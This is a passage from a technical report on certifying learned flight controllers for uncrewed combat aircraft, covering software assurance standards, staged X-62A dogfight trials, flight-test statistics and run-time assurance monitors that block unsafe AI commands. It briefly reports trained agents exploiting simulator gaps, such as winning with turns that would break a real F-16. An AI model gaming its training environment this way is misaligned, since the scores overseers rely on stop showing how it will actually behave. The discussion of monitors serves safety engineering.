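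The calculation leaves out other aircraft. A crewed fighter flying beside the prototype is at risk for as long as they fly together, even over empty desert. A release might therefore allow the prototype to fly alone but require a wide gap between it and the crewed fighter until the prototype has a better record.

### How engineers assure conventional flight software

Engineers cannot reliably estimate how often software will fail, so they rely on how rigorously it is developed. The main civil standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA issued in 2011 and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issued as ED-12C. Military authorities also use it. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) lists it among the authority's existing assurance frameworks.

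For example, a rule might allow the landing gear to extend only when the operator has commanded it and the airspeed is below 250 knots. Engineers first write this rule as a high-level requirement. They then write low-level requirements that specify details such as which sensor to read and what to do if two sensors disagree. Programmers write code from the low-level requirements. The team records the trace between requirements and code in both directions, and tracing from the code back to the requirements reveals any code that no requirement calls for.

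Testers write tests from the requirements, not from the code. While the tests run, a tool records which parts of the program they exercise, a measure known as structural coverage. A line that no test exercises points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there.

The required coverage depends on how bad a failure would be:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage |
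|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every statement and every outcome of every decision, with each condition shown to change its decision on its own |
| B | Hazardous | Every statement and every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | None |
| E | No safety effect | None, and the standard sets no other objectives |

The landing gear rule has two conditions, and three tests are enough for Level A: a command at 240 knots, which should extend the gear, and a command at 260 knots and no command at 240 knots, neither of which should. Comparing the first test with each of the others shows that each condition affects the result on its own. Testers can also be fairly confident that the gear will extend on command at 200 knots without testing that speed, because 200 and 240 knots follow the same path through the code.

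### Why a neural network does not fit

A learned controller that keeps a wingman in formation might take ten numbers, such as speed and distance from the leader, and pass them through two layers of 256 units each to produce four commands. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. This network would have 69,636 weights and constants, all set in training.

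Suppose the wingman is required to stay at least 500 feet from the leader. If the network has this behaviour, it comes from thousands of weights that also affect every other manoeuvre, so an engineer cannot trace the requirement to specific weights that implement it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier European study that calls the link between requirement and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic".

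Structural coverage can still be measured, but it no longer reveals much. The program that runs the network is a short loop of multiplication and addition. A single run executes almost every line, and a few more runs cover both outcomes of the check for a positive number. If someone replaced the trained weights with random ones, the same tests would still achieve full coverage, even though the aircraft might fly into its leader.

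The tester also loses the reason for assuming that results hold between test points. Each of the 512 units can be on or off, giving up to 2^512 combinations, each with its own formula for turning inputs into commands. Most of these combinations never occur in practice, but nobody knows in advance where the software will switch from one formula to another. A good result at 240 knots is therefore weaker evidence about performance at 200 knots than it was for the landing gear.

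*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* also objects that a fixed model can respond differently to identical inputs. Language models that choose words partly at random do this, but trained flight controllers seldom do, so the lost traceability and uninformative coverage are more serious problems for aircraft.

The US Air Force reached a similar practical conclusion in the advisory *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022). Neural networks and similar software typically do not meet all the verification expectations for Section 15 of MIL-HDBK-516C, which covers computer systems. The advisory does not forbid them, but it tells programmes that use them in safety-critical functions to consult the service's experts early, since they may need a special architecture and their own set of standards and methods of compliance.

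Mathematical proof could fill some of the gap. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes Reluplex, a program that proved ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Such a proof covers every input in a stated range, which testing cannot do. But the networks were small, and in a later comparison of several tools for air-to-air collision avoidance, none was both complete and able to handle large networks. Someone also has to define a property precisely before a program can prove it, which is easy for "stay 500 feet from the leader" but not for "fly sensibly near the leader".

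### Learning assurance

If the code says little about behaviour, engineers can examine the things that produced the behaviour. This is the idea of learning assurance, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) developed in its guidance on machine learning. Conventional development follows a V, with requirements and design down one side and testing up the other. EASA's W-shaped process adds a second V for data and training. For the formation controller it would go roughly as follows:

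1. Engineers write requirements and define the operational design domain, which here means the range of speeds, heights, distances and sensor conditions.
2. They gather data, check that it is accurate and covers this domain, and set some aside for testing.
3. They choose the type of network, the training method and the measures of success, and record why.
4. They train the model and check it on the data that they set aside.
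5. They convert the model into the version that will run on the aircraft and check that the conversion has not changed its behaviour. Flight computers may use less precise arithmetic than the machines that trained it.
6. They test this version on the real hardware and then in the whole system, against the original requirements.

The requirement to stay 500 feet away now traces to data and test results for close formation flying. This is an improvement because it can reveal that the training data contained hardly any night flights or fast approaches. But it does not restore the old kind of trace, because ten inputs divided into only ten bands each produce ten billion combinations, and no team will collect data for them all.

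Combat aircraft pose a further difficulty because designers often train their controllers by reinforcement learning, in which software practises in a simulator and receives a score. There may be no fixed dataset to inspect, so the quality of the simulator and of the scoring rule matters instead. The Military Aviation Authority suggests supervised learning from large, high-quality datasets as an example of a suitable method for early applications. EASA's earlier guidance covered only its two lower levels of automation. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that a June 2026 concept paper extended the guidance to reinforcement learning and more advanced automation.

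A joint committee of SAE International, an American engineering body, and EUROCAE has been working on an industry standard since 2019. The committee is called G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE, and the standard will be published as both ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That month, slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The same page gives June 2027 as the target for a separate report on reinforcement learning and the gaps in the standard, so the first edition is unlikely to settle how combat aircraft with learned software should be cleared.

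Publication will not make the standard binding on military authorities either. In Britain, an applicant who wants to put AI in a certified military aircraft has to agree an approach with the Military Aviation Authority case by case, and the draft standard is one of several pieces of guidance to consider.

### Keeping the learned part outside the core

Most designers would prefer not to wait. They put the learned software outside a flight-critical core, which consists of the flight control software and the monitor that enforces safety limits. The argument for this arrangement is:

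1. Engineers have certified the core by conventional methods.
2. The core checks every command from the learned part and blocks any that would break a safety limit.
3. The learned part therefore cannot make the aircraft unsafe, and need not be certified.

Run-time assurance has official support. ASTM (2021), an American standards organisation, published a practice for showing civil authorities that a run-time assurance system keeps an uncrewed aircraft's behaviour acceptably safe. For uncertified drones, the Military Aviation Authority recommends manual overrides and "kill" switches as well as conventional safety monitors.

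A prototype's core is often not certified. The design of an aircraft on a flight release, by definition, does not substantially comply with its certification basis, and the gaps may include the flight controls. Conventional software can also be wrong, as when the autopilot caused a YFQ-42A to crash in testing. For an experimental aircraft, engineers can defend only the claim that they understand the core well enough for these flights over this range.

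The claim that the core checks every command depends on details of the wiring and the computer. If the core and the learned software share a processor, a fault in the learned software could use up memory or computing time that the core needs. If they share a sensor, one wrong height reading can cause errors in both. The core must also react early enough. An aircraft descending at 300 feet per second that needs 900 feet to pull out will hit the ground if the core reacts at 800 feet. The section on run-time limits explains how designers deal with this.

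Even if both claims hold, the conclusion is too strong. The core can only enforce limits that someone has written into it, and a command within all of those limits can still be tactically dangerous. A wingman might cross in front of its leader just as the leader is about to fire, with its speed, height, acceleration and distance all within limits. It might also turn on its radar at the wrong moment and reveal where both aircraft are, or burn the fuel it needs to get home by a safe route.

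Engineers could add a limit for each case they think of, such as a forbidden zone in front of the leader's nose. But the zone should exist only when the leader might shoot, so the core would need information about the leader's intentions. Enough additions would turn the core into a large tactical program, and designers wanted a small core because large programs are hard to verify. This seems to be a limitation of the approach, and more engineering will not entirely remove it.

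The learned part's reliability still affects flight safety. Suppose it issues one unsafe command per flight hour and the core misses one such command in 10,000. An unsafe command then gets through about once in 10,000 hours. If better training cuts unsafe commands to one per 100 hours, the same core lets one through about once in a million hours. Separation is therefore a good reason to ask for less evidence about the learned part, but some is still needed. Separation supports the narrow claim in premise 1, that the aircraft can fly safely within its limits. The staged trials must test whether the learned controller behaves sensibly inside those limits.

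### What happens when the software changes

Separation also affects how quickly a programme can update its software. Suppose a team retrains the formation controller to hold position more precisely. Under the US Air Force's *Modification Airworthiness, Relatedness and Reportability Determination* (2024), the programme first decides whether the change is related to airworthiness. The change is related if engineers need to verify that it complies with any criterion in MIL-HDBK-516 outside the sections on systems engineering and system safety. If it is not related, the programme completes the process with a description of the change and an authorised signature.

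If the change is related to airworthiness, engineers assess the risk of each hazard before mitigation. If the worst risk is Serious or High, the change is "reportable" and the service's central airworthiness authority handles the approval. Otherwise, an engineer with delegated authority can usually approve it. Delegates may treat a minor change as reportable, but they may not treat a reportable change as minor.

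The path an update takes can depend on the separation argument. If the formation controller were part of the flight-critical software, a bad update could cause a collision, and the unmitigated risk would almost certainly be Serious or High. If an approved core already prevents collisions, the programme might argue that the new network needs no fresh check against the handbook. Under the bulletin, engineers can count compliance evidence that an airworthiness authority has already approved, although its example concerns environmental tests on existing equipment. The authority would have to judge whether the same reasoning extends to a safety monitor guarding a new neural network.

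With conventional software, an engineer can usually work out what a change will affect. The FAA's *AC 00-69* (2017), a guide from the US civil aviation regulator, describes a change impact analysis that starts from the last released version and lists corrections, new functions and any changes to tools or processes. If a programmer alters the landing gear rule, the team can trace which requirements and tests the change affects and leave most of the others alone.

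Retraining can change every weight in a network, so a controller that improves at close formation may get worse at joining up from a distance, without warning to the team. The cautious response is to repeat all the tests after each update. If a full set takes six weeks and a new version arrives every three weeks, the team falls further behind with each version. It can skip versions, repeat only some tests, or move more tests into simulation, but the last two options leave the new clearance with less flight evidence than the old one had.

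The number of aircraft and software combinations adds to the work. Two aircraft types, two autonomy packages and three current versions of each package make 12 configurations. One approval can cover several configurations, but only if the supporting assessment includes them all. Even extending an existing flight release from the central authority requires a written request at least 30 days before the release expires.

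The Department of the Air Force has tried to shorten the process. In 2024 it said that airworthiness assessments during a test campaign should "inform, rather than interrupt" the flying, though programmes must report any new High risk immediately. It also reported that a partial procedural change had improved the timelines for software updates on the T-7A, a crewed training jet, by 77%. Much of the delay therefore appears to have been administrative. The improvement is weak evidence about learned software, where finding out what has changed is harder.

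The Air Force Test Center has authorised some of its chief engineers to issue flight releases for modifications that comply with MIL-HDBK-516C. This could speed up approval of frequent updates, but neural networks in safety-critical functions typically do not comply in full. A learned controller is therefore most likely to qualify if the programme has kept it out of those functions.

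## Staged flight trials of a learned controller

Premise 2 is that the learned controller has behaved as predicted at each earlier stage. This premise needs separate evidence because keeping the controller outside the flight-critical core does not show that it behaves sensibly within the core's limits. Test teams gather that evidence through build-up, the flight-test practice of starting with the least hazardous test point and moving on only when results match predictions.

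A team testing a controller that keeps a wingman in formation might first fly it 5,000 feet from the leader in level flight, then at 3,000, 1,500 and 500 feet, and only then try the 500-foot position in a turn. Before each test point, engineers write down how close they expect the wingman to get to the leader. If they predicted 1,450 feet and the wingman closes to 1,300, the team stops, even though nobody was in danger, because the same model produced the prediction for the next point.

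Engineers can predict the response of conventional flight controls quite precisely, but a learned controller may choose a manoeuvre nobody thought of. *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms* (Livermore and Leonard, 2020), a handbook for testers at Edwards Air Force Base, points out that unexpected behaviour is not necessarily wrong. The team therefore has to predict a range of acceptable results. If the range is too wide, almost anything will match it and premise 2 becomes nearly worthless.

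### Simulation, then the real computer

Developers usually train a combat controller in simulation, so they also test it there first. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes trained programs, called agents, fighting millions of simulated dogfights a day against a league of improving opponents.

Teams can find gross faults cheaply in simulation, including in situations too dangerous to fly. Livermore and Leonard expect teams to run most test points in simulation and fly only the most important ones. But a simulator cannot reveal a problem that depends on something its builders left out. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the early simulations for the X-62A's dogfights had no rules against overloading the airframe. An agent could have won with a turn that would break a real F-16. The developers added structural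 limits before the live flights.

Before live flight, Shield AI required an agent to win more than 90% of the fights it began on the offensive and lose fewer than 10% of those it began on the defensive. The company also measured how smoothly the agent used the controls and how accurately it aimed the gun. These figures are weak evidence of safety by themselves, because an agent could win 95 fights in 100 and fly into the ground in the other five. The limits at which the team would call off an engagement are more relevant to premise 2. Two of these limits were a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum distance of 1,000 feet from any other aircraft.

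In the next stage, hardware-in-the-loop testing, the software runs on the aircraft's real computer while a simulator supplies the sensor readings and responds to the software's commands. This can reveal timing faults. Suppose position reports always arrived promptly on the developers' machines, but other programs on the flight computer delay some of them by 40 milliseconds. If two aircraft are closing at 1,200 miles per hour, the gap between them shrinks by 70 feet in that time.

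The aircraft is still a model at this stage, so any errors in the model remain hidden. The team can reasonably move on once the real computer meets every timing deadline and reproduces the earlier results within a stated tolerance. The team also has to check that everyone's software works together. Johns Hopkins APL, a university research laboratory, wrote the layer that connects each developer's agent to the X-62A. The laboratory has also coordinated changes to the agents, test points, control laws and onboard software for every flight test in the dogfighting programme since late 2022.

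### A crewed aircraft with an imaginary opponent

The first real flights usually use a surrogate, an aircraft that stands in for the one the software will fly. Livermore and Leonard suggest starting immature software on small drones, where a crash costs little.

Flight tests of even a small aircraft can expose errors in a simulation. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), a learned controller steered a real aircraft to within 0.3 metres of its target, although early flight tests had been difficult. The controller oscillated the rudder heavily, as it had in simulation. But approaches from behind the target, which had worked best in simulation, had no clear advantage in the air.

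A crewed surrogate such as the X-62A exposes the controller to the speeds and forces of a full-size fighter. A safety pilot can take over, and the team can restrict the flight to give that pilot time to act. For the Have Leash formation test, Hobbs and colleagues described a permitted range of speeds and manoeuvres narrower than the aircraft's safe limits, which left the pilot room to recover.

A real aircraft can be tested against a simulated opponent. Testers call a physical aircraft "live", a simulated one with a human operator "virtual" and a simulated one controlled by a computer "constructive". Livermore and Leonard give the example of a collision-avoidance test in which a live aircraft flies towards a constructive one. The software reacts as it would to real traffic, but there is no second aircraft to collide with.

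Such flights show how the controller performs in real air with a real engine, but not whether its sensors would have found the opponent or what a human opponent would have done. Before introducing another real aircraft, the team should see the controller repeatedly keep its distance from simulated ones, including when their reported positions are late or slightly wrong.

Livermore and Leonard also propose grading the software like a trainee pilot, on qualities such as decision-making and awareness of airspace. A single "dangerous" grade would fail the test and end the event immediately. An evaluator could give that grade if the aircraft flew uncomfortably close to a boundary without crossing it. This grading relies on the evaluator's judgement, but it can catch bad habits that a numerical limit would miss.

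### The Air Combat Evolution trials

The best-documented example of this progression is Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began in 2019. In the programme's simulated contest in August 2020, the winning agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. DARPA had planned to fly smaller aircraft next. SpaceWar's *ACE program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) quotes programme manager Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron as saying that the team instead went straight to the X-62A and saved a year or more.

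AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counts 12 test flights between 1 and 16 December, shared between ACE and its own programme. ACE's agents fought computer-generated opponents at close range, and AFRL's fought a simulated adversary beyond visual range. DARPA (2023) reports that four organisations supplied agents for ACE, and that the team varied the starting conditions and the adversaries. The weapons were simulated, so the flights provided no evidence about carrying or releasing a real missile.

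Hefron reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", without listing them. Shield AI says that in its early test flights, its agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot, and the pilots suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to range. Engineers added the rule to the agent's training, and precision and safety improved in the next tests.

The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*), an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that the flights took place in three test windows between December 2022 and September 2023, and that the agents were reprogrammed almost daily.

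In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The trials began with defensive manoeuvres, in which the human attacker could largely control how close the two aircraft came. Next came offensive engagements, in which the agent had more control over the distance. The team left nose-to-nose engagements until last. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart.

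Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch to disengage the AI during the dogfights. An official quoted by TWZ said that the agents broke none of the training rules, which human pilots also follow. This is good evidence that the flying looked acceptable to experienced pilots. But Kohler does not say how often the X-62A's automatic safety trips disengaged an agent, so the record does not show how close the agents came to the limits that trigger them. Hefron declined to say who won the dogfights.

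The X-62A and its F-16 opponent also exchanged data directly throughout, as the Air Force later disclosed, according to TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’*. The agent therefore did not have to find the F-16 or work out where it was going from imperfect sensor readings. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by an Air Force test pilot, lists real sensors and non-cooperative adversaries among the things the X-62A's work had not yet included.

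### Real sensor data in 2026

The X-62A's HAVE HEAT trial of April 2026 addressed the sensor problem. According to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the aircraft carried a Legion Pod, which finds other aircraft by their infrared emissions. An agent used the pod's live data to steer towards a T-38, a two-seat training jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights.

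Tracking a target with an infrared sensor is harder than following a position that the target transmits, because the sensor does not directly measure range and its readings can be noisy or briefly disappear. But TWZ mentions no attempt by the T-38 to escape, and intercepting an aircraft is simpler than fighting one. A combat aircraft would need to handle close combat and live sensing at the same time, and the X-62A's trials have so far tested them separately.

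Another 2026 trial, HAVE REMY, was more directly relevant to premise 2. The Aviationist (2026) reports that Test Pilot School students flew Lockheed Martin's missile-evasion agents through more than 100 test points and gave feedback on software that monitors how closely an agent's performance in flight matches its performance in simulation. Lockheed Martin described the transfer from simulation as "robust", but the published account gives no error figures.

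Testing is also spreading beyond a single aircraft. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit, under the VENOM programme. A pilot aboard can use a switch to return the jet to human control. DARPA plans to use a group of these F-16s to test several agents together.

### The uncrewed prototype

In the last stage before weapons trials, testers fly the software on the aircraft that will use it. The YFQ-42A had been flying for about six months before the February 2026 test of Collins's Sidekick software. Flying the airframe first makes later faults easier to trace, because engineers already know how the aircraft behaves without the mission autonomy.

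This stage can reveal problems with the new airframe, its sensors and the delays in its links to the ground. It also tests whatever has replaced the safety pilot. But the flights are still few and take place in good conditions over a controlled range, so they show little about how the aircraft would perform in a long deployment or against a determined enemy.

Before fitting even an inert missile, the team should fly the manoeuvres planned for the weapons tests and confirm that the results match predictions. It should also demonstrate a substitute for every action a safety pilot performed on the surrogate. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) quotes the Air Force describing its weapons work as a "deliberate, phased test progression" that began with inert missiles.

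### What 21 clean flights show

The 3/*n* limit on the failure rate after *n* clean trials comes from a short calculation. Suppose a controller has the same probability *p* of failing on every flight, and one flight's result does not affect the next. The chance of *n* flights without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

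For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost 3. For 21 flights the exact formula gives 13.3%, so a controller that failed on about one flight in eight would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 21 without a failure.

The same reasoning applies to hours if failures occur at a constant rate. Showing a rate below one per million hours requires three million hours without a failure, which would take one aircraft 342 years of continuous flying. A hundred aircraft flying 300 hours a year each would need a century, and a single failure would raise the required total to about 4.7 million hours.

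The same problem arises with self-driving cars. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) calculates that about 844 million failure-free miles would be needed to show a rate below 7.1 failures per billion miles, with a safety factor of two. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* reached a similar conclusion about life-critical software. It also found that reliability growth models, which estimate future reliability from past failures and fixes, do not remove the need for excessive testing.

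Even the 13% figure is too favorable to the ACE agents, because it applies only if all 21 trials tested the same controller. The team flew agents from several developers and changed them almost daily. If the final version of an agent had flown only three times, the bound for that version would be 63%.

The upper bound on the failure rate also depends on what counts as one trial. If all 27 HAVE HEAT intercepts succeeded and were independent, the bound would be about 10%. But intercepts on the same flight share the weather, the sensor and probably the software version. Counting each of the eight flights as one independent trial would raise the bound to 31%. The right figure is probably between the two.

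A team can do better by including what it knew before the flights. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) reviews conservative Bayesian inference, in which analysts state a limited prior belief and then assume the least favourable version of it. Suppose a team is 90% confident, from earlier evidence, that a controller fails on no more than one flight in 1,000. After 21 clean flights, even the least favourable version of that belief supports almost 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. But confidence in the original claim of one in 1,000 stays at 90%, because the true rate might be only slightly worse, and 21 flights are too few to detect the difference. The team would still need good reasons for the original 90%, and most of them would have to come from simulation.

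### How far simulation can fill the gap

Simulated hours are easy to accumulate. In *Tradeoffs When Considering Deep Reinforcement Learning for Contingency Management* (2024), a study of automated decisions for new kinds of civil air transport, agents gained more than 266 million hours of simulated flight during training. That is nearly 90 times the three million hours calculated above. The study nevertheless concludes that both the simulator and the agents need rigorous verification and validation.

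Validation means showing that the simulator predicts real flights closely enough for a stated purpose. Let *s* be the controller's failure rate in conditions the simulator represents properly, and *m* the share of real flights that involve something the simulator gets wrong. In the worst case, the controller fails on all of those flights, so its overall failure rate could be as high as about *s* + *m*. Three million simulated flights without a failure would put *s* below one in a million. But if the simulator has been validated only by correctly predicting 21 real flights, *m* could still be 13%, and more simulated flights would not reduce it.

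Engineers can argue that *m* is smaller, since they understand much of the physics and most errors in a simulator will not cause a crash. But they have to justify that argument separately, because running more simulated flights does not strengthen it.

One way to check a simulator is to give it the commands from a real flight and compare its predictions with what happened. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this for a real quadcopter chasing a simulated target. Over steps of a hundredth of a second, the typical error in predicted horizontal velocity was 0.07 metres per second. Over one second, errors of that size would add up to 7 metres per second if they all pointed the same way, or about 0.7 if they were random. A simulator therefore needs checking over whole manoeuvres, even if it is accurate from step to step.

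Another approach is to simulate many slightly different aircraft. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses a flight model from members of the Test Pilot School, repeatedly draws uncertain aircraft parameters at random, and treats the real aircraft as one more draw. This covers errors in the values of known parameters if the range is wide enough. If the model omits an effect, such as the turbulent wake behind a lead aircraft, every draw will omit it too.

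Learned controllers make validation harder because training rewards any manoeuvre that scores well in the simulator, including those that work only because the simulator is wrong. A model that accurately predicts how an F-16 responds to human pilots may be inaccurate at the unusual combinations of speed and angle that an agent tends to use. Some validation flights therefore need to use the agent itself. An official with the research laboratory's programme told AFRL that such flights were critical for checking how reality differed from simulation. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said in an interview published by Fortune (2024) that "it's all guesswork" until you fly.

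It also helps to report simulated and real flights separately. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026), a study of drones commanded by language models, calculates failure rates only from simulated flights and describes each real flight individually. A claim of "10,000 successful flights" for a combat aircraft would mean little if it didn't distinguish simulated flights from real ones.

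### What survives retraining

After engineers retrain a controller, evidence about the unchanged airframe, flight computer and safety monitor remains valid. Evidence about the simulator remains valid wherever the new controller flies much as the old one did, but a more aggressive version may go outside the conditions in which earlier flights checked the simulator. Test results for the old controller are only indirect evidence about the new one, because they show that the training method can produce good behaviour but not that it did so this time.

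Regression tests repeat earlier tests to check whether a change has broken anything. In simulation, a team can repeat nearly all of them, starting the old and new versions from identical conditions. It can also feed recorded flight data to both controllers and look for where their commands differ most. Those moments are good candidates for new test flights, as are cases in which an earlier version failed or came close to a limit.

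Testers can also use the reason for a change to decide what to test. After Shield AI trained its agent to approach a gun shot more gently, for example, testers would have wanted to know whether it now spent longer in front of other opponents or defended less well. The team should also keep some scenarios secret from the developers, because if engineers retrain an agent until it passes a familiar set of tests, the passes are weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

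Flight tests need a much shorter list. Livermore and Leonard recommend repeating certain points to check that earlier data is still relevant. With every version, a team might fly the same five manoeuvres, chosen to cover the main parts of the flight envelope, and add a few that target the latest change. If one of the five gives a different result and nobody can explain why, the team should return to an earlier stage of the build-up.

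The X-62A team worked much faster than this would normally allow. Engineers could switch agents in minutes, and AFRL reports that its team could update an agent from flight data and fly the new version within hours. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that engineers loaded software from laptops beside the aircraft, and sometimes after take-off.

They could do this because the flights' safety did not depend on the agent's record. The safety trips stayed the same when the agent changed, and a pilot was ready to take over. Gray told The Air Current that the team was giving the aircraft to "completely unproven robots", but he classed every test as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. In Prince, Valpiani described the X-62A as a place to try immature software that might perform poorly.

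Rapid updates were therefore a sensible way to improve the agents, but they produced little statistical evidence about any one version. Before a live shot, a programme would have to freeze the software and repeat enough of the build-up testing with that version. After each later change, it would have to decide again how much to repeat.

### Whether a crewed testbed flatters the software

The X-62A may make AI look more capable than it is. A pilot is ready to correct the AI's mistakes, the F-16 airframe has flown for decades, and the team decides when each engagement begins. Under the Have Leash plan, a human pilot would fly the aircraft into the range before the test began and out of it after the test ended. A CCA has to manage the whole flight in a new airframe with new flight control software. No number of X-62A flights would have revealed the sort of autopilot fault that caused the YFQ-42A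 crash.

The X-62A's safety pilots did not take over during the dogfights, so they did not correct the flying that people later praised. The proven airframe also helps in testing, because engineers who see something odd can suspect the new software first. The X-62A can also imitate other aircraft, and AFRL gives the MQ-20, a jet-powered drone, as an example. A controller could therefore fly something that handles like a drone while a pilot is still aboard.

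The reply is convincing about the learned controller. The dogfights showed that such software can manoeuvre a fast jet close to another aircraft without alarming the pilots on board, which nobody could have established in a simulator. They do not show that a complete CCA is safe, because they did not test its sensors, computer, data links or flight controls. Given the X-62A's results, a reviewer might reasonably let a CCA programme begin with fewer basic manoeuvres, but should still require it to repeat the most hazardous manoeuvres on the new aircraft.

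The safety pilot also affects what a team is willing to try. An official quoted by TWZ credited the X-62A's safety features with allowing "elevated technical risks" with the agents. A programme that copied the X-62A's pace of updates on an uncrewed jet, without equally trustworthy protection, would take a risk that the ACE team never took.

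## Run-time limits on what the AI can command

Premise 3 is that unsafe commands are blocked. On the X-62A, automatic limits and a safety pilot blocked them, which let the team change its AI agents almost daily. A combat aircraft with nobody aboard needs equipment that can block unsafe commands without a safety pilot.

### The parts of a run-time assurance system

A run-time assurance system has four parts:

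- The untrusted controller is whatever engineers cannot fully verify, such as a neural network.
- The monitor tracks the aircraft's state and, in most designs, the command that the controller has just issued.
- The backup controller flies a simple manoeuvre that engineers have verified, such as rolling level and climbing.
- The decision logic determines which command reaches the flight controls.

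Suppose a network commands a steep descent. The decision logic predicts the aircraft's path if it followed the command for one control interval, perhaps a twentieth of a second, and then flew the backup manoeuvre. If the predicted path stays within limits, the command goes through. Otherwise the backup takes over. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes this check as part of the Simplex architecture, the classic switching design.

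A run-time assurance system has to deal only with the situation the aircraft is in, whereas engineers who verify a controller before flight try to show that it will behave safely in every situation it could meet. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that the safety system gets no harder to verify as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not verify it again when they change that controller. This is the main advantage for a programme that retrains its network every few weeks. They also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

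An automatic monitor can react in a fraction of a second, faster than a human safety pilot can notice a problem and act. But it reacts only to quantities that engineers chose to measure, while the pilot can also respond to problems that nobody listed in advance, such as a strange vibration.

### The X-62A's safety trips

According to The Air Current, engineers proved the X-62A's system of "safety trips" in the late 1990s, and it monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, three things happen:

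1. The system disengages the experimental controller.
2. It stabilises the aircraft.
3. It transfers control to the safety pilot.

The published account does not list the limits, but they may include limits like those in the X-62A simulation used in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024). That simulation stopped whenever the aircraft exceeded a limit on quantities such as angle of attack, sideslip, roll rate, speed or control-surface movement.

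Recovery can be unnerving. The test pilot Bill Gray told The Air Current that things "still look like they're going bad initially" after a trip and then slowly improve.

Gray's low-risk rating for the AI flights makes sense even for the worst command an agent could give. If a command pushes the F-16 towards a limit, a trip takes control from the agent and returns it to the test pilot with room to recover. A bad agent would cause more trips without making each one much more dangerous. The team also left the trips unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft's computers for AI in 2022, so two decades of experience with them still applied.

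An uncrewed jet can copy the first two steps, since its conventional flight control software can disconnect the mission autonomy and level the wings. The handover is harder to replace because a remote operator sees the aircraft through a data link, which adds delay and may have failed. An aircraft descending at 300 feet per second loses 600 feet during a two-second delay.

The backup manoeuvre therefore has to end in a state the aircraft can hold without help, such as a level orbit well inside the range. An operator can then take over without hurrying, at least until fuel runs low. If the backup fails, an independent flight termination system is the last resort. None of these substitutes has a pilot's ability to recognise a problem nobody anticipated, so the low-risk rating does not automatically carry over to an uncrewed aircraft.

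### Auto GCAS, a system already in service

The US Air Force has used run-time assurance on its F-16s since late 2014, with the human pilot as the untrusted controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to aircraft hitting the ground while under control.

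Hobbs and colleagues' tutorial describes a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another jet, radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the time of the third call, the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) took over and saved the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor was alert but could only send messages, and the calls did not help, so a plan that relies on a remote operator risks the same failure.

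The latest public count is at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave this figure in December 2026 when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) gave the same total three years earlier, so either no saves have been confirmed since or the company has not updated its figure.

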